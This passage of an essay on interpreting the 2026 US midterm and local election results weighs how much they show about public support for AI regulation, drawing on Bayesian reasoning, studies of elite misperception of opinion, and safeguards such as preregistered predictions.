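More votes would not correct for campaigners having chosen towns already hostile to data centers. In such towns, the restrictive side might win 95% of contests if most Americans would restrict data centers and 85% if they would not. Each win would then be only about 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For the claim that the public wants AI companies to report safety incidents, that ratio may be close to 1, since people who are happy with AI can also object to noise and higher bills.

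### Three claims and the evidence for them

People made three main claims based on the elections: that the public wants AI regulated, that the issue changes how people vote, and that politicians will act. In the table, evidence is "strong" if it would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, "weak" if it would be slightly more likely, and "none" if it would be about equally likely.

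| Evidence | The public wants AI regulated | The issue moves votes | Politicians will act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary loss (Bores) | None: the winner also supported regulation | Weak: a loss was likely either way | Weak: the winner promised similar rules, but has one vote of 435 |
| General-election wave | None: prices, the war and the president can explain it | Weak: most winners would probably have won without the issue | Weak: Congress often responds to such elections, but not necessarily on AI |
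| Exit-poll item (56%) | None: it measured importance, not which side voters took | Weak: wording alone shifted a similar figure by 24 points | Weak: legislators may believe the figure |
| Local measure | Weak: data centers are a proxy, and more people worried about bills | None: nobody had to give up a preferred candidate | Weak: new governors promised to pause construction, not to regulate AI companies |
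| Group's win rate | None: the groups' advertisements mostly left AI out | None: most of the candidates were favourites | Weak: a good record can frighten legislators even if it is misleading |
| Randomised experiment | Weak: the average effect mixes what people want with how much they care | Strong: chance decides who sees which position | None: the subjects are voters |

The only strong entry describes what an experiment on candidates' AI positions could show, and it covers only voters who learn those positions. The experiment in OpenAI's TrueDot poll tested question wording instead.

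Opinion polls are better evidence for the first claim than any election result. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's nationally representative survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. A public that wanted AI left alone would be very unlikely to give these answers. But "too little" doesn't specify how strict a law should be or whether it should override state laws, so the 65% can't settle the dispute between Leading the Future and Public First.

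The third claim depends partly on what politicians think voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) cites field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. If politicians are that responsive, errors in what they hear can affect the law.

### Assuming that the public agrees

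Many people who interpret elections for a living are unelected. In *The people think what I think*, Furnas and LaPira (2024) studied lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and others whose work brings them close to government. They asked participants whether they supported each of ten policies and what share of the public they thought did, then compared these estimates with a survey of likely voters.

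Furnas explained on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) that people who strongly favoured a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 percentage points, while strong opponents underestimated it by about the same amount. If 60% of the public supports a law, its strongest supporters in Washington would put support at about 72% and its strongest opponents at about 48%. Psychologists call this a false consensus effect. It was about the same size for strong and weak partisans, and for people whose jobs require neutrality and those who work for a party.

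Society Today's *Egocentrism in politics* gives the average error as 13.7 points, but reports that the 3,743 respondents were only 5% of those invited, so they may not be typical. Most of the ten policies were also associated with Democrats. In an outside check, *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis, replaced the voter survey with a separate national one, and got largely the same results.

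Policy staff at AI companies and advocacy groups do similar jobs to the people in this study. If they make the same error, an executive who wants light rules and a campaigner who wants strict ones would disagree by more than 20 points about what the public wants, and each would sincerely believe the public agreed with them. They may be slow to notice the error because so much of the debate happens among insiders. A guest interviewed by Robert Wiblin pointed out that about half of Americans don't have a college degree, and was glad to hear people in AI say they were surprised by how far the public's views were from the experts'.

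American politicians made a different mistake in 2012 and 2014, when they overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 surveys of politicians in those years, mostly state legislators and candidates for state legislatures, and compared their estimates of local opinion with survey data. Politicians in both parties made this mistake, by more than 20 points on gun control. Republicans made the larger errors, but wishful thinking can't explain why Democrats erred in the same direction.

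A more likely cause is who contacts politicians. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Broockman and Skovron expected that the bias could shrink or reverse if different people became more active. On AI, the bias could go in either direction. Company lobbyists have easy access to legislators, while the residents who fill a hearing on a data center mostly come to object. A legislator who hears mainly from those residents may judge local opinion of the data center correctly and still overestimate how many constituents want a law on AI models.

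Volunteers who talk to voters face the same problem. In the comments on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, one canvasser in Manhattan estimated that 90% of people wanted to discuss AI in depth. Another found that most people who stopped for long had a grievance about something else. Both described people who had chosen to stop, and the first had steered conversations towards AI.

### How the same evidence can push people apart

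Two people can see the same results and end up further apart than they began. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) explains this with a small change to Bayes' rule. In its model, some evidence clearly supports one side and some is ambiguous. People immediately interpret the ambiguous evidence as support for whatever they already think is more likely, and later remember only the interpretation. A perfect reasoner would remember that evidence as ambiguous and ignore it.

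Applied to AI, their worked example might involve two analysts, one 75% confident that voters want AI regulated and the other 25% confident. Both see four clear results and three ambiguous ones. Three of the clear results support the claim and one counts against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 for the side it supports.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 75% | 25% |
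| After the four clear results only | 92% | 57% |
| After also interpreting the ambiguous ones | 99% | 14% |

The clear evidence alone would have led the second analyst to think the claim more likely true than false. But the analyst counted each ambiguous result as evidence against the claim, and so became more sceptical than before. Fryer and colleagues call this double updating, because the prior belief counts twice, once in deciding what the evidence means and again in the update.

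They also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read research summaries on climate change and the death penalty, rated whether each summary supported one side, and stated their beliefs before and after. People's readings depended on their prior beliefs, with a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between those at opposite extremes. More than half of the subjects moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, but this result is weaker than the first because people whose beliefs moved at random would also have had two chances to move outwards.

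The 2026 campaign produced a lot of ambiguous evidence. The post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* argued that Leading the Future's attack advertisements didn't mention AI safety because the group's position on it was "wildly unpopular". That may be true, but Public First's advertisements mostly left out AI too, so supporters of either group can take the other's silence as evidence for their own side.

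### When disagreement is not bias

People with different beliefs should sometimes react differently to the same report. Resisting a result is therefore not always motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who reports seeing a coyote outside her house. The listener believes her because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she reports a polar bear, the listener rightly assumes she is mistaken.

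An advocate who knows of many polls in which most people want AI regulated has good reason to doubt a new poll in which only 20% do. The advocate would like the new poll to be wrong, but someone with no stake who knew of the same polls would doubt it too.

This makes motivated reasoning hard to demonstrate even in an experiment. Researchers often describe the same study to two groups but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics, or present the same information but vary which party endorses it. If people trust the congenial version more, researchers usually infer that political wishes distorted people's reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that such designs change other things along with the motive. For example, readers usually already have reasons to expect the conclusion that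 suits their politics.

A disagreement about Bores or the exit poll doesn't show that either side is being dishonest. Better evidence of dishonesty would be someone changing standards to suit the result, for example by dismissing one primary as too small a sample when it goes badly for their side and citing another as proof when it goes well.

### What Flynn's supporters learned from losing

Carrick Flynn's defeat in a 2022 congressional primary in Oregon led to unusually frank retrospectives, because many of his supporters were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often publish their reasoning. The main retrospective, *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, appeared just after the primary. Its writer had donated the legal maximum to Flynn and admitted that politics had weakened supporters' reasoning as the vote approached.

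For example, a betting market gave Flynn and his main rival, Andrea Salinas, about a 50% chance each. Supporters took this to mean that the race would be close, so a few extra votes could decide it. The post pointed out that it could just as well mean that nobody knew who would win, since the odds would also be 50% if each candidate were equally likely to win by 20 points. Salinas went on to win by two to one.

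The same post's writer became more optimistic about future candidates from the movement after Flynn's defeat, because he had finished second of nine despite having few local connections and little political experience. The writer guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they prepared properly. A loss can justify more optimism if the candidate did better than expected. But supporters had treated this race as a coin toss, and a win would surely have made them more optimistic too.

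A local Democratic organiser replied in the comments that supporters had missed what the campaign looked like in Oregon. Federal records showed fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. The organiser thought the money would have done more for pandemic prevention if donors had used it to approach Salinas, the likely winner. Another reader doubted this would have achieved as much.

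*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a later critique, complained that nearly all the early retrospectives were about how the movement could win next time, and hardly any addressed whether it should run candidates at all. In a discussion collected in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, one commenter came closer to a proper test by asking how much the money had shifted the odds and pointing to research on campaign spending for an answer.

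Advocates' accounts of 2026 are less thorough so far. Hiscott and Hendrycks were cautious about AI's effect on the congressional results, but they still called the midterms a success for supporters of AI regulation. Their headline, "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation", is accurate if it means that many such candidates won, but readers could easily take it to mean that they won because of their position on AI.

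On the other side, Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, told Axios in response to Bores's defeat that the group would keep backing candidates who favour a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". His statement did not mention what the group had learned from the result.

### Safeguards against the convenient reading

Being conscious of bias and examining arguments harder is probably not enough, though the Flynn retrospective suggested it was the best defence. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, tested a warning to officials about projecting their own opinions onto voters. Officials projected less after the warning, but they were no better at judging what the majority thought.

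Writing predictions down before the vote is a stronger safeguard, because it limits the freedom to choose a convenient test later. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other things also changed over those years, but registration probably contributed to the drop.

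A few commentators did something similar in 2026. In August the writer Jeff Maurer, a critic of the Democratic left, expected the left to claim credit for a good year, so he set out how to measure whether left-wing or moderate candidates did better. He then applied the test in *How Leftists and Moderates Did in the Midterms* (2026). Maurer openly wanted one side to do badly, but he had committed to a measure before he knew the results.

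A forecast made before the election also helps analysts judge whether candidates won because they were well chosen or because their party had a good year. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (2026), the commentator Matthew Yglesias reported that most of the candidates recommended to his readers for donations had won. He cautioned against giving the selections too much credit, because the country had voted over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested.

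A second safeguard is for analysts to ask how they would have interpreted the opposite result. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in 1984 on students with strong views about the death penalty, who were judging studies of whether it deters murder. Asking the students whether they would have judged the same study equally good if it had found the opposite greatly reduced their bias, while asking them to be fair and unbiased did little.

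Under Bayes' rule, a person's confidence before an election must equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by that result's probability. Take an advocate who gave Bores a 36% chance of winning and was 50% confident that his stance on AI helped him. If a win would have raised that confidence to 70%, the loss has to lower it to about 39%, since 0.36 × 70% + 0.64 × 39% comes to 50%. An advocate who would have treated a win as proof but calls the loss uninformative has broken this rule. Piper avoided one form of this problem by calling Leading the Future a failure the day before the vote, when the result couldn't influence the verdict. The verdict would have been a better test if Piper had also said what result would prove it wrong.

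Analysts should also choose the reference class, the set of elections to which they compare this one, in advance. Fairshake's 2026 record was about 92% across all its races but 56% in the competitive ones. On the morning after the election, White counted 12 competitive races that had a result and in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. The groups' side had won three, or 25%. All three percentages can be correct, so a group that chooses among them afterwards can pick the one that supports the conclusion it wants.

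Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence for this safeguard. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a short training course, which taught volunteers to look for comparable past cases, made their political forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. The course also taught other techniques, so looking for comparable cases may account for only part of the gain.

Asking an opponent to review a reading of an election has the least experimental support. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe a case in which two psychologists who disagreed designed experiments together, with a third as arbiter, and still disagreed about parts of the results. But critics often know facts that supporters haven't looked for, such as the contribution records in Oregon. Even a friendly reader can help. One commenter on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* noticed that its estimate of what donations could achieve was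 about a quarter of its author's estimate from six months earlier, and the author explained the change.

### What to decide differently

A small update should rarely change a decision. Suppose a group thinks candidates like Bores are worth funding if there is at least a 40% chance that their stance on AI wins votes. If his defeat lowers its estimate from 50% to 47%, it should still fund them. If its threshold were 48%, the defeat would reverse the decision, but the group would have expected nearly the same value from either choice.

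Analysts can help most by stating which claim a result bears on and how likely that result would have been if the claim were false. An article on data centers and the midterms could then report a large update about local opposition and a small one about votes for Congress, instead of a single verdict on AI. Analysts should also publish their tests for 2028, including the list of comparable candidates without AI money, before the groups choose their candidates.

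The local votes should change AI companies' plans about where and how to build. A developer should expect to lose a referendum on a new site unless the project or the town is unusual, and should find out what residents would accept before asking a council to rezone the land. The elections give the companies much less reason to change their positions on AI laws. Companies that want light rules can't count Bores's defeat as support, nor can those that want stricter rules count the Republican losses.

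The companies also need better information about public opinion than their own staff's impressions. OpenAI and Anthropic could jointly pay for a survey on safety reporting and federal preemption. If both accepted the questions before seeing any answers, neither could easily dismiss the results.

The companies and their executives should judge political spending meant to influence legislators by what legislators do. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He also thought Public First had wanted to say that it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. A donor who wants better laws should ask how much a champion adds when the rival would vote the same way.

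Advocates of regulation can fairly say that most Americans tell pollsters they want more of it, but they should not say that voters demanded it in November. They might also follow the Oregon organiser's advice and put more effort into working with whoever wins, since Micah Lasher supported much the same AI rules as the candidate they had backed against him.

Advocates have some encouraging cases. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, kept pushing an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it, and then won a state senate contest in June. Axios took results like this as a sign that challenging the industry isn't politically toxic. Fiefia's win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win. It is weak evidence that the bill won him votes, and other legislators will want to know how many candidates like him lost.

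### Popular policies and good policies

Even perfect evidence that the public wants a law would not show that the law is good. Whether a rule on safety reports prevents accidents depends on what companies would report, who would read the reports and what those readers could do in response. Most voters have had no reason to study those questions. For the same reason, a company can't refute the case for a safety rule by showing that the rule is unpopular or that few people care about it.

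The best argument for trusting majorities on such questions is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make mistakes independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But voters who get their information from the same advertisements and news stories tend to make the same mistakes, much as the 41 local contests moved together. And even if mistakes are independent, the majority is almost certain to be wrong when each voter has only a 45% chance of being right.

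Public opinion has more authority on questions about what people value. Residents know better than any expert how much they mind the noise from a data center, and they have a claim to be heard about risks that others impose on them. A legislator may also have a democratic duty to give weight to a majority's wishes even while doubting its judgement. That is a reason to find out accurately what voters want, but the legislator still has to work out whether a bill would achieve it.
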